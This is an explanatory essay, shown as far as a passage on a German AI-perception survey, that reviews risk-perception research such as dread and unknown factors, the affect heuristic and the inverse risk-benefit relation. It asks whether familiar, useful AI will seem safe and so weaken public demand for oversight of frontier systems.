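# Why familiar, useful AI feels low-risk to the public, and what that means for oversight

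## How people judge the risk of a technology

Risk perception is a field of psychology that studies how people judge danger. It developed in the 1970s, when public opposition to technologies such as nuclear power puzzled industrialists and regulators. Researchers distinguish *perceived risk*, which is how risky people say a thing is, from *assessed risk*, which is the harm estimated from expert judgment or statistics. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because public support for regulating AI may depend on how dangerous it feels, which may be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

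Radiation is the standard example. Medical X-rays and nuclear power both expose people to it, yet most people regard X-rays as fairly safe and nuclear power as very dangerous. In the early 1980s Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* how four groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power 1st and X-rays 22nd. College students ranked them 1st and 17th, and members of a business and professional club ranked them 8th and 24th. The fourth group, made up of experts, ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

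Ignorance of how many deaths each activity causes can't fully explain lay people's risk ratings. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the same three psychologists compared ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for 25 of the 30 activities. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that "risk" seemed to mean annual deaths to them, while lay ratings followed them only moderately. But when researchers ask lay people to estimate annual deaths, their answers are fairly close to the technical figures. So lay people must have something else in mind as well when they call a thing risky.

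For nuclear power, a large part of that something else was disaster. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year turned out to be a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. An official study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. (That count leaves out later cancers, and the estimates for nuclear power rested on uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. Assessed risk is not the same as true risk.)

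### Inferring acceptable risk, and asking about it

Research on the subject started from the policy question of how safe is safe enough. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to answer it with accident records and economic data instead of a questionnaire. He assumed that society had already reached, by trial and error, a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so the data would show which trade-offs people accept. This method is called *revealed preferences*.

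Starr compared miners' wages with their accident rates and estimated the risks and benefits of activities such as driving, flying and using electric power. The public seemed willing to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as eating food preservatives, that brought the same benefit. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

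Some people took these results for laws, although Starr himself had hedged them. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reran the analysis on Starr's own data. Miners earn part of their wage for ordinary work rather than for danger, so Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic rate of two dollars an hour, and the cubic relation became roughly linear. For voluntary activities the best-fitting exponent was 1.8. For involuntary ones Starr had only four data points, and one, natural hazards, had no benefit figure and was placed arbitrarily on the chart. Without it the exponent rose to about six. The fitted curves for voluntary and involuntary activities also crossed, so no constant factor of 1,000 separates them.

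Otway and Cohen raised a deeper problem that better data would not solve. Death records show how large a risk was, but people accept or refuse a risk based on how large it seems to them.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two co-workers instead asked people directly about risk. Their 76 participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their spouses, and the 30 items ranged from vaccinations and home appliances to handguns. This became the founding study of the *psychometric paradigm*, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for the dimensions behind the ratings.

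*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the procedure almost word for word. One group rates the risk of dying from each item, giving the least risky item a 10 and scoring the rest in proportion, so a 200 means twenty times as risky. Another group rates each item's benefits to society in the same way, ignoring the risks. Both groups then say whether each item's current risk is acceptable, could be higher, or is too high, and by what factor. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives an acceptable level of risk.

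In 1978, half of these judgments were that the item should be safer, which counts against Starr's assumption that society has already found its balance. Perceived risk had almost no relation to perceived benefit across the 30 items. *Acceptable* risk rose with benefit, but only modestly, with a correlation of 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) Starr was right that people tolerate more risk from things they find beneficial, but the relationship in these data is much looser than a cube law.

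### From nine scales to two factors

The last part of the 1978 questionnaire turned out to matter most. Participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far personal skill or care can avert harm
- whether the risk is new or old
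- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

These scales overlap. For example, when people call a risk voluntary, they also tend to call it controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical method, uses this overlap to describe each hazard with fewer numbers.

The researchers first average the participants' ratings of each hazard on each scale, which gives a table with a row for each of the 30 hazards and a column for each of the nine scales. They then compute the correlation between all 36 pairs of scales. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, ratings of dread and of likely death correlate at 0.75, and the two knowledge scales correlate at 0.85. Finally, the researchers compute factors, which are weighted sums of the nine scales. The first factor captures as much of the variation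 among the hazards as possible, and the second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

Each scale has a *loading* on each factor, which is simply the correlation between the two. The square of a loading is the share of that scale's variation that the factor accounts for. So a factor's share of all the variation is

(l₁² + l₂² + … + l₉²) / 9

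where l₁ to l₉ are its loadings. In the 2016 study the squared loadings came to 4.23 for one factor and 3.31 for the other, or 47% and 37%. Two numbers per hazard therefore keep 84% of the variation in the original nine.

Researchers name each factor by looking at which scales load heavily on it. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, the *unknown factor* consisted of poor knowledge among the people exposed (0.98), newness (0.88), poor scientific knowledge (0.85) and delay (0.83). The *dread factor* consisted of dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88), catastrophic potential (0.85), likely death (0.67) and involuntary exposure (0.65). The division was less clear in 1978, when the dread scale loaded about equally on both factors, but it became clearer in later studies.

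Each hazard's scores on the two factors then serve as coordinates on a map, with dread running from left to right and the unknown from bottom to top. Bicycles sit at the bottom left, well known and hardly dreaded. Commercial aviation is also well known but lies far to the right. X-rays are on the left and fairly high up, since people feel calm about them without understanding them very well. Food preservatives are higher still, at about the average for dread. On the early maps nuclear power sat at the extreme of both factors. Some of Fox-Glassman and Weber's average ratings, from people they surveyed in 2013, show where these positions come from:

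| Item | Dread (7 = most) | Kills many at once (7 = most) | Unknown to those exposed (7 = most) | Perceived risk (least risky = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 5.28 | 5.97 | 3.59 | 64 |
| X-rays | 2.49 | 2.01 | 3.89 | 20 |
| Commercial aviation | 4.49 | 6.00 | 2.63 | 34 |
| Food preservatives | 2.44 | 2.86 | 4.73 | 17 |
| Handguns | 4.36 | 4.04 | 1.78 | 77 |
| Bicycles | 1.61 | 2.33 | 2.22 | 20 |

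The table partly explains the X-ray puzzle. People think those exposed to X-rays and to nuclear power understand the risk about equally well, and they rate scientific knowledge of the two almost the same. The two technologies differ in dread, along with catastrophe, lethality and control. Usefulness can't explain the gap, because participants gave nuclear power a higher benefit score (58) than X-rays (44).

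### How the map has held up

Fox-Glassman and Weber had only 75 usable participants, recruited online, and only 33 of them rated risks. Even so, the rankings of the 30 items had changed little since 1978, with rank correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. The nine scales also produced two factors similar to those found in 1978.

Over those decades, nuclear power dropped from high on the unknown factor to 10th of the 30 hazards, but it still came second in perceived risk, behind only handguns. Vaccinations became both more dreaded and more unknown, and *Risk Perception of the COVID-19 Vaccines* (Wong and Yang, 2023) found the same trend in a 2021 survey of 1,025 Americans. So technologies do not reliably come to seem safer the longer they are on the market.

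When Fox-Glassman and Weber predicted perceived risk from the two factors in the 2016 data, dread raised it, as expected, but the unknown factor *lowered* it by about as much, so better-known hazards seemed riskier. Slovic and colleagues had earlier found almost no correlation (0.05) between a hazard's familiarity and its perceived risk, compared with 0.68 for dread. The reversed sign shouldn't be given too much weight, because the well-known hazards include smoking, handguns and motor vehicles, which visibly kill many people. Comparing different hazards also can't show how perceptions of one hazard change as people get used to it. Still, the founding data of this tradition give much stronger support to the claim that dread makes things seem risky than to the claim that familiarity makes them seem safe.

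One result from the 1978 study did not replicate. In that study, the riskier an item seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced (correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups). In the newer study the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, neither significant. If this finding is reliable, it would count against any theory in which perceived risk drives the wish for safety measures. But it is hard to interpret because the underlying answers are strange. On average, participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be about twelve times safer, while leaving smoking and handguns roughly as they were.

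Small samples were a general weakness. Chambers (2022), in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, published the reviews of a planned replication, in which the reviewer Toby Wise remarked that nobody had yet made a well-powered or preregistered attempt to replicate the 1978 findings. (Preregistering a study means fixing its methods and analysis in advance.) Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, have since partly filled this gap. They had 382 people rate the risks and benefits of 24 activities, including nine new ones tied to current worries such as global warming and fake news. The dread and unknown factors appeared again in the averaged ratings. This is probably the best evidence that the map extends to hazards few people were thinking about in 1978.

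*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study from SUNY Buffalo, tested the nine scales on Americans' views of the COVID-19 pandemic, the mpox outbreak, and the vaccines against each. Five scales behaved as expected for all four risks. Catastrophe, dread and fatality went together, as did the public's and scientists' lack of knowledge. The other four scales were less consistent. For two of the risks, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. This matters for AI because many people's worries about it centre on control and consent. Researchers can't assume that a person who feels they have no control over AI will also dread it.

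The map also depends on which questions researchers ask. When participants rate hazards on a scale for threats to future generations, they appear to care about such threats, but Slovic and colleagues cite work in which people answering open-ended questions about industrial facilities never mentioned them. They also describe a study by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who asked people directly which hazards resemble each other and got a different arrangement. For instance, people put homicide close to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the scales are quite different from theirs.

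### Averages and individuals

Nearly all of these results compare hazards using ratings averaged over many people, so they may not apply to individuals. Suppose everyone rates nuclear power 6 or 7 for dread and bicycles 1 or 2, and everyone thinks nuclear power is riskier. Dread and perceived risk will then be perfectly correlated across the two hazards. But people who rate nuclear power 7 for dread may think it is no riskier than people who rate it 6.

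Slovic and colleagues studied how 95 lay people judged 30 hazards. Across the hazards, perceived risk correlated at 0.68 with dread and 0.71 with the severity of consequences. They then took one hazard at a time and tested whether the people who dreaded it more, or thought its consequences more severe, also thought it riskier. These correlations averaged only 0.19 for dread and 0.26 for severity. For nuclear power they were somewhat higher, at 0.24 and 0.37.

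Some of the drop in individual data is an artefact, because individual ratings include careless answers and differences in how people use a scale, which averaging removes. Also, if everybody dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do. Gerald Gardner and colleagues addressed this in 1982 by seeking out people who disagreed, including Sierra Club members, nuclear engineers and car wash attendants. Among their 367 respondents, they found many of the relationships that hold across hazards. But Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, with a larger sample and a newer list of hazards, again report only modest support for the two factors in individual data.

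People also combine risk and benefit in different ways. Slovic and colleagues describe an analysis by A. R. and J. J. Tiemann that sorted participants into four types. "Polarised" participants saw highly beneficial activities as low in risk, and vice versa. "Trade-off" participants saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial. Of the other two types, one focused mainly on benefits and the other mainly on risks. The argument that useful things seem safe fits polarised people very well but does not fit trade-off people at all. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found a very strong inverse relation between risk and benefit in individual data, although averaged ratings had shown none in 1978 or 2016.

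The strong correlations of the psychometric paradigm come from comparing different hazards. Most surveys about AI instead compare groups of people, such as users and non-users, and ask them all about much the same thing. A researcher who expects a correlation of 0.68 from one kind of comparison to hold in the other will be disappointed.

### An argument about artificial intelligence

Researchers have begun to rate AI on the same scales as older hazards. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk, including AI and nuclear energy. The findings on perceived risk can be applied to AI in a five-step argument that the public will not press very hard for control of the most powerful forms of AI.

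1. **People judge risk partly by feeling.** Dread predicts lay ratings of risk far better than the death toll alone would lead one to expect.
2. **What seems useful therefore seems safe.** If people consult one overall feeling about a thing to judge both its benefits and its risks (psychologists call this the *affect heuristic*), then a thing they like will score well on both.
3. **The AI that most people know is familiar and useful, so it seems safe.** They meet it as a chatbot, a translator or a search tool.
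4. **That feeling extends to frontier systems**, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the products built on them, whose worst dangers may be quite different from those of a translation app.
5. **Demand for oversight follows perceived risk, so it will be weak.** Oversight here means rules, testing, licensing or inspection of AI developers by a public authority. Slovic and colleagues found that people wanted the strictest regulation for the hazards they dreaded most, so a technology that nobody dreads should attract few calls for it.

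The same two factors also allow the opposite prediction. A technology that people regard as new, poorly understood, beyond their control and possibly catastrophic belongs in the upper right of the map, where nuclear power started. If people see frontier systems this way, a pleasant experience with a chatbot may do as little to reassure them about those systems as a painless X-ray does to reassure them about nuclear reactors.

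## Why useful things tend to seem safe

The higher people rate the benefits of an activity or technology, the lower they tend to rate its risks, and vice versa. Psychologists call this pattern the *inverse relation*. It is odd because usefulness and danger are separate properties. For example, the fun of roller blading doesn't make skaters any less likely to collide with cars.

### The relation one would expect

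If people's ratings of risk and benefit followed the facts, the two would be unrelated or would rise together. Often the same property makes a thing both useful and dangerous. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein give examples in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*: people looking for fertile fields end up on floodplains, put fertilisers and pesticides on poorer soil to make it productive, and take drugs whose side effects are proportional to their potency. Making such things safer often makes them less useful.

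Selection has a similar effect. People put up with a dangerous thing if it is useful enough, but Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) pointed out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that societies tend to ban dangerous things that do little good. Suppose all possible technologies are split equally into four groups: useful and dangerous, useful and safe, useless and dangerous, and useless and safe. Usefulness and danger are then uncorrelated. If society gets rid of every useless and dangerous technology, the correlation between usefulness and danger among the rest is +0.5.

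Real societies are less thorough than this (cigarettes are still on sale), and Finucane's team hypothesized the positive relation but did not measure it. Still, neither line of reasoning gives a reason to expect a negative relation. If people's ratings show one, it probably comes partly from how people judge, and perhaps also from which things researchers ask them about.

### Three ways to calculate the correlation

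Researchers report the inverse relation as a correlation, but they calculate it in three ways:

- *Across technologies.* They average everybody's ratings of each technology and check whether the technologies with higher average benefits have lower average risks.
- *Within one person.* They take one person's ratings of many technologies and check whether that person sees less risk in the ones that he or she finds more beneficial.
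- *Across people.* They take a single technology and check whether the people who see more benefit in it also see less risk.

A strong negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across technologies is poor evidence about psychology. Cigarettes do a lot of harm and little good, and solar power is roughly the opposite, so even an unbiased judge would produce a negative correlation from a list with enough such items. The same is true of one person's ratings of many technologies. But when researchers compare different people's views of a single technology, its actual properties can't explain why its fans think it safer than its critics do, although differences in what people know about it still could. This correlation across people, the kind most AI surveys yield, therefore matters most for the argument.

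Across technologies, the results range from nothing to nearly perfect. At the low end are the 1978 study and its repetition by Fox-Glassman and Weber. (Later writers often credit the 1978 study with the inverse relation. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, do so, although the abstract of the original, *How safe is safe enough*, reports "little systematic relationship" between risks and benefits.)

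At the other extreme, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found a correlation of −0.85 between perceived risk and perceived benefit across 64 activities rated by 187 young Swedes. People who rate both might adjust one answer to suit the other, so the researchers also had 195 people rate only the risks and another 193 rate only the benefits. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.86, so adjusting answers can't be the reason.

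The list of activities, which ran from taking cocaine and shoplifting to reading and drinking water, is probably a large part of the reason. In a follow-up with 41 students, cocaine averaged 6.2 out of 7 for risk and 1.6 for benefit, while reading averaged 1.4 and 6.1. People can arrive at those ratings without a mental shortcut. Including illegal activities such as taking cocaine and shoplifting also puts back some of what selection removes. Among recreational activities alone, the correlation in the first study was only −0.35.

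| Study | Across technologies | Within one person (mean) | Across people (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox-Glassman and Weber, separate raters | 0.07 | – | – |
| Skagerlund and colleagues, separate raters | −0.86 | – | – |
| Skagerlund and colleagues, same raters | −0.85 | −0.50 | – |
| Skagerlund and colleagues, 41 students | −0.77 | −0.54 | – |
| Finucane and colleagues, no time limit | −0.62 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
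| Finucane and colleagues, time limit | −0.69 | −0.45 | −0.37 |

The first two figures in each of the bottom rows leave out cigarettes and solar power, two extreme items. With them included, the correlations across technologies were −0.75 and −0.80. The most important figure is the −0.12, which means that when people had as much time as they liked, those who saw more benefit in a given technology saw only slightly less risk in it.

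### Feeling as a common source

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found the pattern robust across two measures and concluded that people to some extent confuse risk with benefit. Their main addition to the earlier work was to link the pattern to a person's overall evaluation of the activity. People who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

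Slovic, Finucane and others developed this into the *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge things by *affect*. Affect here means a quick feeling that something is good or bad, which a person may not even notice. On this account, people's mental images of a thing carry positive and negative feelings picked up over a lifetime, and people consult those feelings when they judge it. For example, people can say how they feel about nuclear power more easily than they can judge how risky it is, so they may use that feeling to judge both its risks and its benefits. Someone who does this will rate whatever they like as low in risk and high in benefit.

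Using feelings this way isn't necessarily foolish. In their 2007 review, Slovic and colleagues draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes. These patients kept their intelligence, memory and logic but could no longer attach feelings to the expected consequences of their actions. In a card game, they went on choosing from decks with large payoffs and occasional catastrophic losses, while other players learned to avoid those decks.

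Experts seem to use this shortcut too. The same review describes a survey of members of the British Toxicological Society, whose ratings of risk and benefit were also inversely related. In a second study, the toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemicals, including benzene, aspirin and dioxin in food, from bad to good. They then judged the risk of a very small exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Even at these doses, the worse a toxicologist had rated a chemical, the riskier they tended to judge the exposure. This was true of 95 of the 97 respondents, with a median correlation of −0.50.

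That is strong but not conclusive evidence that a general impression can influence a very specific judgment. A toxicologist who believes that some poisons have no safe dose could give the same answers on principle. The bad-to-good scale also records an opinion, from which the researchers inferred the feeling.

### A small model

A few lines of algebra show how a shared feeling would produce the inverse relation. Take one technology and many people, and let A be how much a person likes it:

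risk rating = −A + e

benefit rating = A + u

Here e is everything else that affects the risk rating, such as what the person knows about accidents, and u is everything else that affects the benefit rating. Suppose that A, e and u vary independently across people, each with a variance of 1. The two ratings share only A, which enters them with opposite signs, so their covariance is −1. Each rating has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

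−1 / √(2 × 2) = −0.5

Nobody in this model reasons that a useful thing must be safe. The correlation appears because liking raises one rating and lowers the other.

The leftover parts e and u may well be related, because people who know a technology well may have heard of both more accidents and more uses, and some people give high ratings on every scale. If e and u correlate at +0.3, the covariance becomes −1 + 0.3 = −0.7 and the correlation weakens to −0.35, even though feeling matters as much as before.

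So we can't tell from the size of the correlation alone how much of the ratings comes from feeling. Suppose feeling accounts for a share w of the variance in each rating. If the remaining parts of the two ratings are independent, the correlation is −w, so a correlation of −0.12 would mean that feeling accounts for 12% of the variance. If the remaining parts correlate at +0.3, the same −0.12 would mean 32%. Feeling can therefore have quite a strong influence even when the inverse relation is weak.

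Another limitation of the model is that it does not specify what A is. Anything that raises one rating and lowers the other would produce the same correlations, whether or not it is a feeling, so researchers have to run experiments to identify A.

### Rating against the clock

Finucane and her co-authors reasoned that people in a hurry have less chance to weigh facts and so rely more on feeling. In their first experiment, 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants, on seven-point scales of risk and benefit to Australian society. They rated every item on one scale, then every item on the other in a new random order. About half worked at their own pace. The rest had an on-screen clock that counted down 5.2 seconds for each item, after which the computer beeped and flashed a warning until they answered.

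The time pressure was fairly mild: students with a time limit spent about 101 seconds on the risk ratings, compared with 127 seconds for the others. Even so, the mean correlation between perceived risk and benefit across people moved from −0.12 to −0.37, and it became more negative for 19 of the 23 items. In the simple model, where the leftover parts of the ratings are independent, feeling's share of the ratings roughly tripled because the time limit reduced the influence of everything else.

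Finucane and colleagues had only 26 people in one group and 28 in the other, so the results for single items are very noisy. Under time pressure, the correlation went from +0.07 to −0.71 for alcoholic drinks and from −0.07 to −0.30 for nuclear power plants. Cellular phones had the strongest inverse relation without time pressure, but with it the relation weakened slightly instead, from −0.44 to −0.36. Only five items showed a statistically significant change. The mean within-person correlation moved from −0.33 to −0.45, which was borderline significant on a one-sided test.

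Time pressure is also an imprecise experimental tool. It reduces careful thought, but people who can't think carefully may fall back on any quick answer, not necessarily their feelings about the technology.

Skagerlund and his colleagues studied the same question by comparing individuals. They gave 41 students the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose three questions each have a tempting wrong answer. One question asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but many people say ten. Students who scored higher tended to have a weaker inverse relation in their own ratings, with a correlation of 0.44. When the researchers controlled for general intelligence, the correlation fell to 0.32, which was only just significant. This fits the idea that the inverse relation comes from quick thinking, but the study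 tested eight measures of ability on a very small sample, so the result needs to be replicated.

### Information about one, ratings of the other

The second experiment by Finucane's team is more important because it tried to change people's judgments. The participants were University of Oregon undergraduates. (The paper gives their number as 213, but the four groups add up to 219, the number used in the results.) They rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each technology, and then rated it again.

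Each group read about only one thing: high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The low-risk text on nuclear power described a good safety record, plants built to resist accidents and federal regulators on site, but did not mention any advantages. The high-benefit text explained that nuclear plants don't depend on dwindling fossil fuels or imported oil, and did not mention accidents. A text about risk should not change the benefit rating if people judge risk and benefit separately, but it should change both ratings if they rely on one overall feeling.

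Among the 56 people in the paper's low-risk group for nuclear power, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating rose almost as much, from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the changes in the two ratings correlated at −0.75.

Individual results were much less consistent than the averages. Each of 219 people completed three trials, for 657 in total. The text moved the rating it was about in the intended direction in only half of the trials. That rating didn't change in a third of them and moved the wrong way in 16%. When the text did work, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, didn't change 31% of the time, and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. Both ratings therefore moved as the theory predicts in fewer than a quarter of trials. The tendency is real, since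 the other rating moved as predicted about twice as often as it moved the opposite way, but it shows up clearly only in averages.

### The replication and an asymmetry

More than twenty years later, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, using the original texts and about seven times as many people. They preregistered the study and analysed data from 1,552 participants, half American and half British. They excluded people who had guessed the hypothesis, which is sensible when participants rate something, read a one-sided text about it and rate it again.

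The main result held up. Comparing the "high" texts with the "low" ones, the rating that people had read about differed by 2.56 points on the ten-point scale, and the other rating differed by 1.15 points in the opposite direction. So a little under half of the effect spilled over. The four texts did very different amounts of the work, however:

| What people read | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change in the other rating |
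| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is high | Benefit falls | Benefit −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rises | Benefit +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk falls | Risk −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk rises | Risk −0.14 |

People who read that a technology had low benefits rated its benefits considerably lower, so they had taken in the information, but their risk ratings stayed the same or fell slightly. The original experiment had shown hints of the same pattern for nuclear power and food preservatives.

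Efendić and colleagues suggest that facts about risk may stir more feeling than facts about benefit. The low-benefit texts were dull. In one, participants read that natural gas can't replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration. The researchers also suggest that people partly sense the real relation between risk and benefit, and know that a technology of little use is unlikely to be very dangerous.

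This asymmetry matters because the argument about AI runs from benefit to risk, the weaker direction. Going from the low-risk text to the high-risk one changed benefit ratings by 1.75 points, while going from the low-benefit text to the high-benefit one changed risk ratings by only 0.48. If AI resembles nuclear power, gas and preservatives in this respect, learning that it is useful will make it seem somewhat safer, but learning that it is dangerous will have a larger effect on how useful it seems. People who find AI disappointing won't start to fear it for that reason.

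Nobody should read much into the exact figures. Neither experiment included a group that rated everything twice without reading anything in between, so some of each change could come from the repetition. If risk ratings drift down a little the second time, for example, then the −0.62 is partly drift. All three technologies were also old ones, on which many participants presumably had settled views. (Efendić's team mention a similar experiment by King and Slovic on new consumer products, and also a study by Raue and colleagues that failed to find the inverse relation at all.)

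### Is feeling the cause?

Both experiments showed that information about one quality changes ratings of the other, but neither showed that feeling is the cause, as both teams acknowledge. They did not measure how participants felt about nuclear power before and after reading, so the role of feeling is an inference. In an unplanned analysis, the replicators found that the change in people's rating of the quality they had read about statistically accounted for part of the change in their other rating. That result would appear whether a single feeling shaped both ratings or people reasoned from one quality to the other.

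Some more direct evidence on feeling exists, but it is mixed. In one earlier experiment, people who had seen photographs of houses in flooded regions gave higher risk ratings, though the photographs could also have taught them something about floods. An experiment on mood found that a bad mood unrelated to the thing being judged strengthened the inverse relation. In the American half of the replication, the relation was slightly stronger among people in a good mood, though few participants reported a bad one.

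#### "Risky" may just mean "bad"

People who rate something as risky may be expressing general disapproval, just as a diner may call a restaurant "overpriced" when the food was poor. Efendić and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it for others to test. It would explain the correlations across people and why time pressure strengthens them, since expressing disapproval takes less time than estimating harm. The toxicologists' answers are harder to explain this way, because the question about tiny exposures was so specific.

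The difference between this explanation and the affect heuristic matters for policy. Under the affect heuristic, people who like a technology believe it will cause less harm. If they use "risky" just to mean "bad", they may have no particular belief about harm, and would answer a question about deaths or accidents differently. In the 1978 questionnaire and its repetition, people were asked about the risk of dying, and neither set of answers showed an inverse relation. This somewhat supports the verbal explanation, although those questionnaires also differed from the later ones in other ways.

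#### Ease of recall

People often judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that psychologists call *availability*. In *How do People Judge Risk*, Efendić (2021) compared this shortcut with reliance on feelings in an experiment on 143 people. He varied how many deaths in their own social circle participants had to recall, and he used images to vary how the risks felt. Recall had the stronger effect, with people who recalled more deaths giving higher estimates of mortality. But the two shortcuts seem to be linked, because his data fit a sequence in which remembering cases changes people's feelings, which then change their judgments.

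Recall alone doesn't easily explain the second experiment by Finucane's team. A paragraph about reactor safety may remind people of safe reactors, but it's not obvious why it would remind them of the advantages of nuclear electricity. Recall seems to better explain why some things frighten people than why useful things reassure them.

#### Trust

A person who trusts the companies and regulators behind a technology has reason to discount warnings about it and believe promises about it. Trust would then raise the benefit rating and lower the risk rating, as A does in the small model. Trust could also have affected the results of the experiments. Participants given the low-risk text on nuclear power read that the federal government heavily monitored the industry, which might have raised their trust in the people running it.

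These studies can't show how much trust contributes, because none of them measured it. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed a classic set of risk ratings in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* and noted that the set had no data on trust or blame. Trust in institutions can't explain the pattern for everyday activities such as reading or drinking alcohol, where there is hardly any institution to trust. It remains a plausible explanation for technologies that large companies control.

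#### Net judgments

The rival explanation that most worried Finucane's team is that people who are asked how risky something is may deduct its benefits before answering. That would be sensible, but the researcher asked only about the risk.

Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that risk ratings are "net" ratings of whether a thing leaves people better or worse off. They averaged 175 people's ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities, and tested which characteristics predicted perceived risk when the others stayed fixed. Expected deaths and threats to future generations raised perceived risk, while personal pleasure and economic gain lowered it, with standardised coefficients of −0.19 and −0.14. (A coefficient of −0.19 means that when pleasure goes up by one standard deviation, the risk rating goes down by 0.19 of a standard deviation.) The effect of personal pleasure was much stronger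 for technologies than for products and activities.

But a shared feeling would also produce negative coefficients, and one detail in the results fits that explanation somewhat better. The same two benefits lowered ratings of *dread* (coefficients of −0.38 and −0.28) about twice as much as ratings of risk, while expected deaths had almost no effect on dread. If people were soberly deducting benefits from harms, we would not expect the deduction to be largest on the most emotional scale.

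Only a little subtraction is needed to produce a sizeable correlation. Suppose that a person's separate judgments of risk and benefit, R and B, are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and that people report R − kB as the risk and B − kR as the benefit. The correlation between the reports is

−2k / (1 + k²)

which comes to −0.5 when k is about 0.27. People who let a quarter of one judgment seep into the other would look just like the people in the small model, without any feeling at all.

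The second experiment by Finucane's team doesn't rule this out. Its authors argued that a careful reasoner has no way to get from "nuclear power is safe" to "nuclear power is beneficial". But a careful reasoner who takes "beneficial" to mean "beneficial on balance" does get there, because a safer plant is better on balance. The time-pressure experiment is a better argument against subtraction. Subtracting takes effort, so a clock should have weakened the inverse relation, and it seems to have strengthened it. The asymmetry in the replication also counts against subtraction, since taking away a technology's benefits should make it riskier on balance. (It counts against the simple version of the affect heuristic for the same reason.)

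The strongest evidence for subtraction comes from comparing Skagerlund's study with the 1978 questionnaire. The 1978 instructions, like those of Fox-Glassman and Weber, asked for gross risks or gross benefits, not what remains after subtracting one from the other, and no inverse relation appeared. Skagerlund's team simply asked how risky or beneficial each activity was, and found a very strong inverse relation. Both designs included separate groups for risk and benefit, so the difference must lie in the instructions, the rating scale or the list of items. None of these studies ran a clean test, which would give two groups the same list and tell only one of them to ignore the benefits.

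The meaning of a low risk rating in a survey about AI depends on how people arrive at it. If liking a chatbot makes people believe it does less harm, the rating reflects a belief about harm, which may be mistaken. If people instead subtract the benefits from the harm, the same rating may come from someone who thinks the chatbot is quite dangerous but worth having, and who could easily want a regulator to make it safer.

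## Which uses of AI seem safe and which seem risky

Most of the evidence for the inverse relation between perceived usefulness and perceived risk comes from older technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. The argument about weak demand for oversight depends on the relation also holding for AI, and strongly enough that the uses people value most seem safe, not just a little less risky than useless ones.

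### Seventy-one scenarios

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 German adults, recruited through an online panel to resemble the population. Each person rated 15 short statements about what AI will do in ten years' time, picked at random from a list of 71. Some statements are about uses ("carries out medical diagnoses"), some are about effects ("destroys many jobs"), and others are closer to science fiction ("considers humans as a threat"). People rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it was positive or negative overall, which the researchers call its *value*. About 230 people rated each scenario.

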